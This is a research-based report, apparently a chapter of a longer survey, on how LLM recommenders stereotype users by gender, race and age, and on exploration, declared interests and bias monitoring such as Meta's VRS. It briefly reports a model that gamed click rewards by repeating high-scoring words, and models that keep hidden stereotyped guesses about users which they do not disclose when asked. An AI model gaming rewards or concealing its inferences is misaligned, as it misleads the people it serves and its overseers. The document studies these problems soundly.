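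Unlike NAVER's prior, Google's prompt doesn't include gender or age, and its suggestions start from what the person has watched. If the model proposes sea life to someone who doesn't care about it, they skip a few videos and the system can try other interests. But the system needs enough viewing history to work, so it can't help new users. Wang, Huang and colleagues also compared results only between heavier and lighter users, so we don't know whether the new interests served men and women, or people in different countries, equally well.

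### Variety, learning and balance

Exploration requires a system to learn from how users respond. A service that fills a list with ten genres but ignores the response only offers more choice. In a test with 300 simulated users, *Exploration on Demand* (2025) found that an exploration method produced the most varied and unexpected lists, but reranking for variety kept the lists much more relevant. Reranking may therefore be enough if a service only needs variety. But variety alone does not remove stereotypes, as the failure of a general popularity penalty in Gan and Dong's tests shows.

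To learn about a person, a service has to use that person's responses to change their later recommendations. If a new user's taste for action films is unknown, the service may learn more from showing one well-chosen action film than from showing a list with a bit of everything. NAVER's comment system learns from the clicks of whole segments, which can correct a false belief about a group but can't help someone who differs from it. For example, it learns which comments women aged 18 to 27 click on, and one woman's clicks barely change the estimates for her segment. If the others ignore the comments she enjoys, the system will correctly estimate that her segment dislikes them and stop showing them to her.

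Balance between groups is another separate aim. A company might want men and women to see similar shares of action films, or to get equally good recommendations. A fixed rule could achieve equal shares without exploration. Exploration can also make the groups less equal, as it may have done at NAVER, where young male users gained and women did not.

### The costs of trying things

Exploratory suggestions can be stereotyped too. Google's model bases new interests on old ones, and a viewing history can reveal a user's gender, so two fans of dance videos might get different suggestions, such as makeup for a woman and sports cars for a man. Nobody has measured whether this happens. But a record of someone's interests doesn't always keep a model from following a stereotype. Shailya and colleagues found that women and transgender students still got many suggestions for social policy programs even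 when the prompt stressed a strong engineering background.

When Wang, Ma and colleagues trained their model on a random sample of viewing records, a few clusters dominated its suggestions, which is a different kind of skew. Training it on ten examples for each of the 761 clusters largely solved this. That change spreads suggestions more evenly over topics, but each group of users could still get a different and stereotyped selection of topics.

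Clicks are also a narrow measure of success. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried using signals such as clicks and viewing time directly to train the model that proposes topics. The model soon began repeating words that scored highly, including "cat", "toys" and "BTS", a South Korean pop group. The share of answers in the correct format fell from over 99 percent to 2 percent. They had more success when they left that model unchanged, had it propose five times as many topics, and used a second model, trained on users' reactions, to choose among them.

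At NAVER, a click meant only that a comment had made someone curious, and most clicks did not lead to reading. The Content Prior was meant to attract readers who would like the comic itself. People who clicked under this prior were slightly more likely to go on reading, though the difference was not significant. But so many fewer people clicked that the number of readers per view fell. A system that learns from clicks alone would reject this prior even if its readers turned out to be the most loyal, and would keep a stereotyped comment that attracted clicks from people who then lost interest.

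Users also have to put up with poor suggestions while the system learns, and a new user may leave. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each person has a point beyond which more novelty stops helping and may make recommendations less relevant or engaging.

The losses from exploration can fall mainly on one group. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) considers two groups who could both test an option that turns out to be worse than what they already have. If one group's existing option is only slightly better and the other's is much better, total losses are smallest when only the first group tests the new option, and the second group benefits from the results without sharing the losses. Baek and Farias prove that policies that minimize total losses are unfair in this way under broad conditions, and they propose alternatives that share the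 losses while increasing the total only slightly. In a recommender, people who already get mediocre recommendations lose the least from a bad one, so a system that minimizes total losses could experiment mostly on them.

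## Can declared interests replace demographic guesses?

A system can learn about new users through exploration, but this means showing them some items they won't like. A service can also ask people what they like, which may take only a minute. Their answers, called declared interests, are evidence about the person rather than the group, unlike age or gender.

### From a menu or a sentence to a prompt

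The simplest method is a menu. Netflix's new members pick a few titles, and other services offer a list of genres or topics. Some menus remain available after sign-up, such as the topic controls on Instagram and TikTok that Trattner (2026) describes in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*

Free text lets people declare interests in their own words. In October 2026, Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). With an editable profile, the system writes a description of someone's taste from their history, and the person corrects it. People also declare interests in passing when they ask a chat assistant for a recommendation.

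A language model can use a person's written description of their interests almost unchanged. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023), one prompt begins "I describe the movies I like as follows", continues with the person's description, and ends with "Then I would also like" and a film title. The model calculates the probability of the title given the preceding text. Repeating this for every candidate film gives a ranking.

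### Why a stated interest should outweigh a group trend

Take again a film service with equal numbers of men and women, where 70 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women prefer action to romance. New members can tick a box marked "action". Suppose 80 percent of the people who prefer action tick it, and so do 10 percent of those who prefer romance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a woman who ticks the box prefers action is

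(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84.

Knowing her gender lowered the service's estimate only from 55 to 40 percent, but the tick raises it to 84 percent. Without her gender, the estimate after the tick would be 91 percent, so the service ranks action films first either way.

The tick is this informative because it concerns the choice the system has to make. If she had written instead that she likes films with a good story, the estimate would have stayed near 40 percent, because fans of both genres are about equally likely to say that.

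### The "action movie fan" test

Andre and colleagues had the 12-billion-parameter Gemma choose films for users with one demographic attribute, as in their cold-start test, and then repeated this with the added information that the user was an "action movie fan". With the added interest, the lists diverged less from the neutral list for many attributes, including gender and the occupation of the user's parents. The drop was especially large for "girl". The researchers conclude that relevant information about a user can reduce the bias. They show the result only in a chart, so the size of the reduction is hard to state.

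Some of the increase in similarity would have appeared however the model treated the groups, because giving everyone the same declared interest narrows all their lists to the same kind of film. Suppose 100 of the 500 films in the catalog are action films. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from the whole catalog share 0.8 titles on average, while two drawn at random from the action films share four. More similar lists also aren't necessarily better ones. A girl who likes action films and documentaries might now get 20 action films, which is closer to what a boy gets but includes no documentaries.

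Action was also an easy interest to test, because the smaller Gemma model had given girls few action films, so the added phrase supplied what a stereotype about girls would leave out. A harder test would use an interest that goes against the stereotype for boys, or one that people don't associate with either gender. Andre and colleagues tested one interest with one model, and only for films.

Their prompts also kept the demographic attribute, so the test measures the effect of adding a declared interest to a demographic fact, not of replacing one with the other. Gan and Dong found that a line about gender or age still moved recommendations toward the group's favorites when the prompt contained 25 of the user's past choices. A service that collects interests therefore has good reason to remove the demographic line as well.

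### Machine learning courses for men and women

*From Interests to Insights* (Van Deventer, Mills and Evrard, 2024) describes a prototype course recommender for the University of Michigan, which offers more than 10,000 courses a year. A student writes a request in plain language, and GPT-3.5 turns it into a description of the ideal course. The system finds the 50 real courses with the most similar descriptions, and GPT-4o recommends ten of them, with reasons.

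The researchers sent requests such as "I am a woman interested in machine learning" and changed only the demographic word. They compared men with women, white with Black students, and gay with straight students, running 100 trials for each attribute. The introductory machine learning course appeared every time. Three other courses varied widely (the rates are approximate):

| Course | Recommended to | Less often or never to |
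|---|---|---|
| Mathematics behind machine learning | Women, 90% | Men, 0% |
| Mathematics behind machine learning | Gay students, 90% | Straight students, 40% |
| Concepts of artificial intelligence | Men, 85% | Women, 10% |
| Concepts of artificial intelligence | Straight students, 75% | Gay students, 0% |
| Foundations of computer vision | White students, 80% | Black students, 0% |

The model recommended the more mathematical course to women and the more conceptual one to men, the reverse of the usual stereotype. An audit that measured only the size of these gaps would have missed this and reported severe gender bias. Van Deventer and colleagues argue that the differences come from the model's sensitivity to small changes in wording. Some courses fit the request so well that they always appear, while others are so close to the cutoff that any changed word can move them across it. They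 can't prove this explanation, but it fits the large effect of harmless rewordings in Gan and Dong's tests. A gap between two groups is therefore not enough to show that a model has applied a stereotype.

The test is weaker as evidence that the system treats students fairly. The 100 trials repeated the same few sentences, so they show how consistently the model answers those sentences, not how it would respond to other mentions of gender or race. A Black student who never sees the computer vision course also loses an option, whatever the cause. Because every request stated an interest, the test can't show whether the interest kept stereotypes out or whether they would have been absent anyway. Shailya and colleagues found stereotyped subject recommendations in a similar task, although with smaller models and whole degree programs instead of single courses.

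### How good is a minute of writing?

Sanner and colleagues measured how well a stated preference works when a system knows little else. They had 153 paid raters describe the films they liked in at least 150 characters and then name five favorites. The description took a median of 67 seconds and the five films 174 seconds. Each rater then judged 40 films, some of them unseen, and the researchers checked how well different methods ranked them. The language model was a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters, and its prompts included examples from three other raters. These are the NDCG scores for unseen films, where higher is better:

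| Information about the rater | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 0.511 |
| None | Most popular films first | 0.534 |
| Five favorite films | Best conventional recommender | 0.577 |
| Five favorite films | Language model | 0.572 |
| Written description | Language model | 0.571 |
| Both | Language model | 0.570 |

The description did about as well as the five films and took less than half the time. Many of the descriptions were quite vague. One rater wrote little more than that comedies are fun to watch with friends and family.

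All of these scores have margins of error of almost 0.04, which is about the difference between the scores for using a description and for showing popular films. So the study is stronger evidence that a short description can replace a few favorite titles than that either is much better than showing popular films. It also didn't test recommendations based on demographics, so it can't show how much better a description works than a guess from age or gender.

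Adding descriptions of disliked films made no meaningful difference. This strengthens the suspicion that the gain from disliked films in Hamad's thesis came partly from the popularity of the recommended films.

### Do people recognize themselves in a written profile?

A system-written profile saves people the effort of describing themselves, but they can only correct it usefully if it resembles them. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) tested whether profiles written by language models resemble the people they describe. Three models each wrote short profiles of 64 Deezer employees, based on 15 of each person's most-played tracks. Each employee rated 12 profiles of themselves and five of other people on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which were which.

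Listeners rated their own profiles higher than other people's. The length of the listening period, from 30 days to a year, made no significant difference, but the choice of model did. In one example, the same 90 days of listening produced three profiles, which the listener rated 4, 4 and 7.

Profiles also fit some tastes better than others. A larger share of rap went with lower ratings for all three models, and a larger share of metal went with higher ones, even after the researchers adjusted for age and long-term listening habits. Women gave slightly lower ratings than men. These differences are tentative because the participants were 64 employees of one company, but they suggest that rap fans would have more to correct in their profiles.

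The comments show what corrections could add. One person said that reggae, a regular part of their listening, was missing. Another loved Carioca funk and Afrobeat but rarely played either because they didn't know how to find good tracks. A person can edit one sentence to declare a taste that a listening history can't reveal because they haven't yet been able to act on it.

Sguerra and colleagues didn't let people edit the profiles, so they couldn't test whether editing helps. Profiles with higher ratings improved recommendations only slightly, if at all. The profile that pleases the listener may not be the most useful to the recommender, and the researchers suggest that a service could keep a separate version for each purpose.

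### Steering a recommender in plain language

Once people have a history, a service has to decide how much a stated wish counts against it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose a simple answer in *CTRL-Rec*. A conventional recommender gives item i a score for user u by adding up predictions of clicks, likes and other behavior. CTRL-Rec adds one more term for the user's request r:

score(u, i, r) = base(u, i) + w · v(u, i, r).

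Here v estimates how well the item satisfies the request, and w sets how much that estimate counts. A language model would be far too slow to judge every item for every request, so the researchers had one judge films against simulated requests and trained a faster model on 220,000 of these judgments. The request can then influence both which items the system retrieves from the catalog and their final order.

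Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with this system and eight with a version that had only genre and decade filters. They rated how easily they could express their preferences at 6.2 out of 7 with plain language and 3.2 with filters alone, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 with plain language and 4.9 with filters. They had already watched 5 percent of the films the plain-language system recommended, compared with 15 percent for the filter version, and marked about as many films as interesting with each. Letterboxd attracts film enthusiasts, who may be unusually good at saying what they want.

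The platform normally chooses w, and if it chooses a value close to zero, the control does almost nothing. Trattner notes that Facebook's new control also combines people's instructions with existing signals, and asks what should happen when someone's later behavior conflicts with an instruction. If a woman asks for fewer romances but watches two of the many she still gets, a system that gives behavior more weight than instructions may undo her request.

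Software on the user's side can get around the platform's choice. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) describes an agent that follows a plain-language instruction by browsing the platform's "related items" lists. GPT-5.6 Luna picks a promising item, opens its page in the background, adds the related items there to a pool, and repeats this up to eight times. It then selects ten items from the pool.

Sato simulated this for 100 users per dataset. The agent followed an instruction to include five older and five newer films 68 percent of the time, while the platform's list never met that goal. The agent also raised the average number of genres among ten films from 5.5 to 8.9. An existing method couldn't improve either result because it only reorders the platform's ten films. Someone shown only romances could ask such an agent for an even mix of genres, but Sato didn't measure whether anyone liked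 the resulting lists.

### What people leave out

Many people won't declare anything. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely touch controls such as genre filters and "see less often" buttons, and that the controls often have little effect when used. Sanner and colleagues' raters wrote their descriptions because it was their job. If a service falls back on demographic guesses for everyone who skips the question, it will stereotype the people it knows least about. Starting them with popular titles, as Netflix does, avoids this, and in Sanner and colleagues' test such films did not score far below personal recommendations.

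Menus also limit what people can express. One Letterboxd user knew the "vibe" they wanted but couldn't assign it to a genre. Someone who loves Tamil cinema may find only "international" on the list, so the system will have to guess again. Instagram extended its personalization controls to the main feed in June 2026, but people couldn't use them to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

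What people say may also differ from what they enjoy. Sanner and colleagues point to earlier findings that people subscribe to podcasts they don't listen to. A stated interest like this can still be useful if the person wants help forming a new habit. Social pressure is more troubling, because if half the boys who like romances don't dare to say so, the records will understate boys' interest in romance by half, and the boys' own answers will seem to support the stereotype. None of the tests above measured how often this happens.

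Declared interests also go out of date. Someone who reads about an illness while a friend awaits test results may not want to read any more about it once the results prove reassuring. Trattner uses this example to criticize feeds that rely on past behavior, but a request for news about the illness would become just as outdated if the service kept it forever. It would help if services let declared interests expire or occasionally asked users whether they still apply.

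### What models add

A language model can also infer too much from what someone says. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, typically a job and one or two hobbies, and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift. Another model then judged whether each claim about the person in the answers went beyond the evidence, and it agreed with a human annotator 95 percent of the time.

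On average, 42 percent of the claims were unsupported. Most of these were plain inventions, but 10.5 percent of all claims relied on a stereotype about a group or occupation. In the gift task, which is the closest to a recommendation, 27 percent of claims were unsupported and 8.8 percent relied on a stereotype. A stated hobby points to a definite gift, such as climbing equipment for a climber. When the models had to describe the person's home, which they had no information about, the stereotyped share rose to 19.8 percent.

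Such guesses can outlast the conversation if the system stores them. In a small trial with two invented people, the five models that stored the most guesses removed at most 5 percent of them from one round to the next, partly because the models were instructed to keep earlier notes. GPT-5.5 kept a note about an "urban professional lifestyle" after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Sun and colleagues recommend labeling each stored item as stated or inferred. A service could then show users the inferred items and let them delete any that are wrong.

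Labels can't reveal a guess that the model never writes down. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated conversations in which users mentioned favorite foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits and asked for advice, such as what else to try if they often ate miso soup. It used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find which group the model associated with the user. After six mentions of things stereotypically linked to Asian people, the probe indicated "Asian" in 98.8 percent of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero.

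Stating one's identity did not always prevent this. When users gave their gender and then mentioned interests associated with another gender, the probe found the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations with Llama. The models are small, and six stereotypical interests in a row are an extreme case. But the test shows that interests people declare in order to be treated as individuals can lead a model to assign them to a demographic group.

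Users would have trouble noticing these guesses, because the models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly about the user's identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct the models' internal activity when users had stated who they were. When users had not, pushing the models toward "no information" generally failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions.

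## What can editorial review and bias monitoring catch?

Users can rarely see the guesses behind their recommendations, so the company running a recommender has to look for stereotypes itself. In editorial review, people choose the items the system may recommend, or check its prompts and a sample of its recommendations. In bias monitoring, the company regularly measures how recommendations differ between demographic groups and follows a rule for acting on the results.

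An editor who approves items one at a time can keep out a film or headline that demeans a group. NAVER Webtoon, for example, screened comments by hand. But an editor who looks only at items can't see who receives them. Suppose the editors of a job service approve 100 genuine, decently paid vacancies, half in engineering and half in office administration. If the recommender shows the engineering jobs to men and the office jobs to women, the service is steering people by gender even though every vacancy passed review.

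An editor who reads prompts and finished lists can catch more. They would notice an instruction to "suit the user's gender", or explanations that recommend the same neighborhood to a Black user for its buses and to an Asian user for its car access. Small differences in how often something is recommended would be harder to spot. If action films made up 35 percent of recommendations to men and 30 percent of those to women, a list of 20 films would include an average of seven for men and six for women. An editor who counted every film in 20 lists for each gender would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three.

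A program can count films in thousands of lists and reliably find a gap between groups, but it counts only the categories that someone has defined. If men and women get equal numbers of action films but nearly all of the women's action films include a love story, a count of action films will miss the difference. The program also can't judge whether a gap is unfair.

### Editors and algorithms at news publishers

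The Los Angeles Times was an early user of a language model for recommendations under editorial standards. *"More to Read" at the Los Angeles Times* (Horn, Alston and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature for unregistered readers who arrive directly at an article. The newspaper has no history for these readers, and asking them to sign up and choose topics doesn't work well, so the system infers their interests from the article on the screen and recommends related ones.

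In a live test, the models raised the click rate by 39.4 percent compared with a list of popular stories. They included a language model called GTE and TF-IDF, a much older method that matches articles by the distinctive words they share. These two did about equally well, so the gain seems to come from using the current article, not from the language model in particular.

This design doesn't require guessing the reader's age or gender, which makes it a useful alternative to a demographic profile at cold start. But the 39.4 percent is an average over all readers, so it doesn't show whether the feature works equally well for different groups.

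Other publishers limit how much of the page an algorithm controls. The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day but has room for only 50 to 60 on its home page, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). Editors traditionally chose them by hand, and the newspaper now builds their judgment into algorithms that help fill the page. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a common compromise in which editors control the core of a news site and the system personalizes other parts based on people's reading histories. Publishers often add rules to filter the stories the system suggests.

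A shared core of stories limits the damage a stereotype can do. If editors fill half the slots with the same stories for everyone, a 10-point gap between men and women in the personalized half becomes a 5-point gap on the whole page. But the gap in the personalized half doesn't shrink, and editors who look only at the stories they chose won't see it.

A language model can also suggest related articles to an editor instead of to readers. Mahmood, Elahi and colleagues studied this in *Can Large Language Models Support Editors Pick Related News Articles?* with the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2, where journalists usually search for related articles by hand. An editor can reject a bad suggestion before readers see it. Editors can practically review one set of links per article, but no newsroom could approve a separate list for every reader.

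### A monitoring procedure

To find out how recommendations differ between groups, a service needs both controlled tests and data on what real users see. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. **Choose attributes and outcomes.** A film service might compare genre shares by gender and age, along with how many people find something to watch. A job service should also compare pay and field of work.
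2. **Run paired prompts.** Testers change only the demographic fact, repeat each prompt several times, and add rewordings that reveal nothing about the user. Gan and Dong's Drift then measures how much a list changes, and their SliceShift measures whether it moves toward the group's favorites.
3. **Compare live exposure.** The service counts what members of each group saw over a month, how high on the list it appeared, and how many different people it reached.
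4. **Set a threshold before looking at the results.** For example, the service could investigate any statistically significant gap of at least 5 points in a film genre, and a smaller one for jobs.
5. **Investigate.** Engineers remove the attribute, then proxies such as names, and compare the output of each stage of the system to find where the gap begins.
6. **Correct the stage responsible,** for example by changing a prompt, a prior or the reranking.
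7. **Retest with new prompts and new users.** The retest should cover every group and the quality of the recommendations, because a fix for one attribute can make another worse, as Rotar and colleagues' fairness instructions did.

Comparing the results of paired prompts with live data helps to locate the problem. If the prompts show a large gap and the live lists don't, a later stage such as reranking may be hiding a stereotype that could return if that stage changes. If only the live lists differ, the cause may be a proxy, a feedback loop or a real difference in what people choose. Live data alone can't separate these causes, because the men and women on a service differ in more than gender.

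Choosing which outcomes to measure depends partly on values. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, recommend first asking what the people affected by a recommender value, then turning this into goals and measures. A job recommender, for example, affects employers as well as job seekers, and government agencies may have to check it for discrimination. These groups' goals can conflict, and Burke and colleagues cite research in which practitioners had little freedom to consult such groups even when they thought it would be valuable.

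There is no standard set of measures for the trustworthiness of LLM-based recommenders. Wang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate it in fragmented and often incompatible ways. A company can therefore learn more from tracking its own results on a fixed test than from comparing them with published scores.

### How many lists does a test need?

The number depends mainly on the size of the gap the service wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of action films for two groups, the usual approximation for the number of recommended films per group is

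n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, so it detects a real gap of this size four times in five. For shares of 35 and 30 percent, n is about 1,370 films per group, or 69 lists of 20.

Detecting large gaps takes far fewer lists. By the same formula, four lists per group would be enough to detect the gap of about 20 points that Andre and colleagues found between "a girl" and a user with no attributes. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of lists needed.

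These figures assume that films on a list are independent, which they usually aren't. A model that starts with three superhero films may well add a fourth. If the correlation between films on the same list is ρ, the required number of lists grows by a factor of 1 + 19ρ for lists of 20. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly triples it, from 69 to about 200. A service can estimate ρ from a pilot test.

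Checking combinations of attributes requires many more lists. Two genders, four age groups and 50 regions make 400 combinations, which need 400 × 69 = 27,600 lists even if the films are independent. If each test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, 400 comparisons would also produce about 20 false alarms in a system that treated every combination alike. Dividing the 5 percent by 400 would prevent most of these, but it would raise the requirement to about 192 lists per combination, or 76,800 in total.

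A program can generate that many lists from artificial prompts. Live data is harder to get, because a region may have only a few dozen new users of a given age and gender each month. The service could test single attributes every month, and test combinations less often with data from a longer period.

### Meta's system for housing, job and credit ads

The best-documented example of continuous monitoring with automatic correction comes from advertising, not LLM-based recommendation. In 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms for delivering housing ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. According to the US Department of Justice's case page *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that the company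 launched the system for housing ads early that year. Meta later extended it voluntarily to employment and credit ads.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. For each ad, VRS first calculates a target from the users who fit the advertiser's criteria. If women in this audience received half of all the ads that Meta showed the audience in the past 30 days, their target share is 50 percent. The system compares the target with each group's share of the views of this particular ad:

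variance = ½ · Σ |target share − actual share|.

If the target is for women to account for 50 percent of the ad's views, but they account for 60 percent and men for 40 percent, the variance is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means 10 percent of the views would have to move from women to men to meet the target.

VRS then corrects the skew through the auction that decides which ad a user sees. An ad's value in the auction is the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. VRS raises or lowers the bid to make the ad more or less likely to win. The module that adjusts the bid receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or gender. A recommender without auctions could adjust its ranking scores similarly.

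The settlement required only a minimum share of housing ads to keep their variance within 10 percent, and a minimum share to keep it within 5 percent. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. The table shows them for ads with at least 300 views, as reported in two editions of its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance limit | Required share of ads | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
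|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met all the requirements in both periods, but Guidehouse checked only part of the process. Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid, calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and tested the method on invented users. It had no access to real people's records.

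The checks still uncovered a fault in VRS, which estimates an ad's target from a sample of eligible users. Meta expected at least 99.9 percent of samples to contain three quarters or more of the users requested, but Guidehouse's March 2024 report states that only 89.8 percent did so in late 2023. Meta discovered this while investigating the results of the test with invented users. Guidehouse calculated that the fault was too small to change the verdict, but the fault shows that a company has to test its monitoring system as well as its recommender.

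Imana and colleagues tested VRS independently by buying 36 pairs of identical ads, including ones for golf, a hair product and college courses. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to activate VRS. Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's targets, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that used VRS. This may make those ads look closer to the targets than they were. Still, VRS clearly made the audiences of very different ads more alike.

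VRS achieved this reduction, but the same budget reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. Researchers call this leveling down, because the gap narrows without anyone gaining. A film service would level down if it closed a gender gap by recommending fewer good action films to men and nothing better to women.

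The voluntary extension to employment and credit ads also seemed weaker. When the researchers labeled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44 percent of its viewers were Black. When they labeled it as an employment or credit ad, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without VRS. This was a single ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that Meta corrected less where the settlement did not require it to.

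Some of the system's weaknesses follow from the choice of measure:

- VRS counts views, not people. Showing a job ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a perfect score if the target is 50:50.
- Every ad counts equally toward the requirement, whatever its size. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of all views, so a company could meet an 81 percent requirement while correcting only about a fifth of what people see. This is a gap in the rules, not evidence that Meta did so.
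- VRS doesn't consider combinations such as Black women, as Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out. It also doesn't ask users which opportunities they want to see.

The settlement and its court oversight were due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. It is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS or meets the settlement's requirements.

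### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has broader rules for recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine recommendations and how users can change those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. They must assess their systems once a year for risks, including discrimination, and reduce any they find.

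Profiling includes the automated use of personal data to predict someone's preferences, so a feed without profiling can't use age or gender to predict a user's taste. But people have to find and choose this feed, and they lose recommendations based on their own history. The feed may also favor whatever the majority watches. In the United States, Meta agreed to offer a non-personalized feed in a 2026 settlement with states over social media addiction, according to *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026).

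The European Commission has begun to enforce the DSA, though mostly over other harms. Its first fine, €120 million, went to X in December 2025, in part for a misleading verification badge, as eucrim reports. Several cases against other companies do concern recommenders:

- In February 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA* lists its highly personalized recommender among the reasons.
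- An investigation of the shopping platform Shein, also from early 2026, covers how it explains its rankings and whether it offers an easily accessible option without profiling.
- The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender. The Commission is investigating the same effect on Facebook and Instagram, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*.

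None of these cases is about demographic stereotypes, but the duty to assess risks could still apply to them. The Commission's criticism of Meta's handling of scam ads on December 3, 2026, shows how it might enforce that duty. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta analyzed the risk poorly and failed to learn from experience, even though the risk stayed largely unchanged over four annual reports. By the same reasoning, a platform that measured a gender gap every year and left it in place would not have done enough. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes a decision, and the maximum fine is 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

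Outsiders have trouble checking these assessments. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta did not give researchers adequate access to public data (EU Reporter, 2025). The Commission also refused to release one platform's risk report because it presumed such reports were confidential. The European Ombudsman called this maladministration and recommended that the Commission assess the report individually.

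### What the measurements can miss

Monitoring by group requires data on who belongs to which group, and this data is often missing or inferred. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but estimates race from surnames and postal areas. Errors in such estimates make gaps between groups look smaller. For example, a service with equal numbers of men and women might infer gender correctly for 80 percent of each. If action films make up 35 percent of recommendations for one gender and 30 percent for the other, the measured shares would be 34 and 31 percent, and detecting the gap would take about 191 recommendation lists per group instead of 69.

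Monitoring can miss people who don't fit its categories. Meta's calculation for sex leaves out anyone who hasn't reported being male or female, so it can't show how the system treats non-binary users. A service could collect more detailed data, but it could then misuse or leak that sensitive information. Meta reduces this risk by estimating race only for groups of users and adding random noise to the totals. The noise distorts results most for small groups, and Meta makes no race estimate for ads with fewer than ten users in the audience. Combinations of traits that few users share are therefore the hardest to monitor while protecting privacy, as well as the hardest to test statistically.

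Even with perfect data, reviewers would have to decide how much recommendations should differ between groups. Suppose men on a film service choose action films 40 percent of the time and women 25 percent. Recommendations that match these choices would differ by 15 percentage points, which a rule requiring equal shares would treat as bias. Giving everyone 30 percent would satisfy that rule but match neither group's average. Matching past choices is also questionable, because earlier recommendations may have shaped them. For job ads, equal exposure among qualified people is easier to defend, because people can't apply for vacancies they never see.

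Group averages can also be correct when many individuals get the wrong recommendations. Suppose half the women on a service love action films and the other half never watch them. If a recommender swapped the two halves' lists, it would still pass any test of the average share of action films shown to women. To find such failures, a service has to check how many users in each group get lists with little of what they have asked for or chosen, and whether the same people get such lists month after month.
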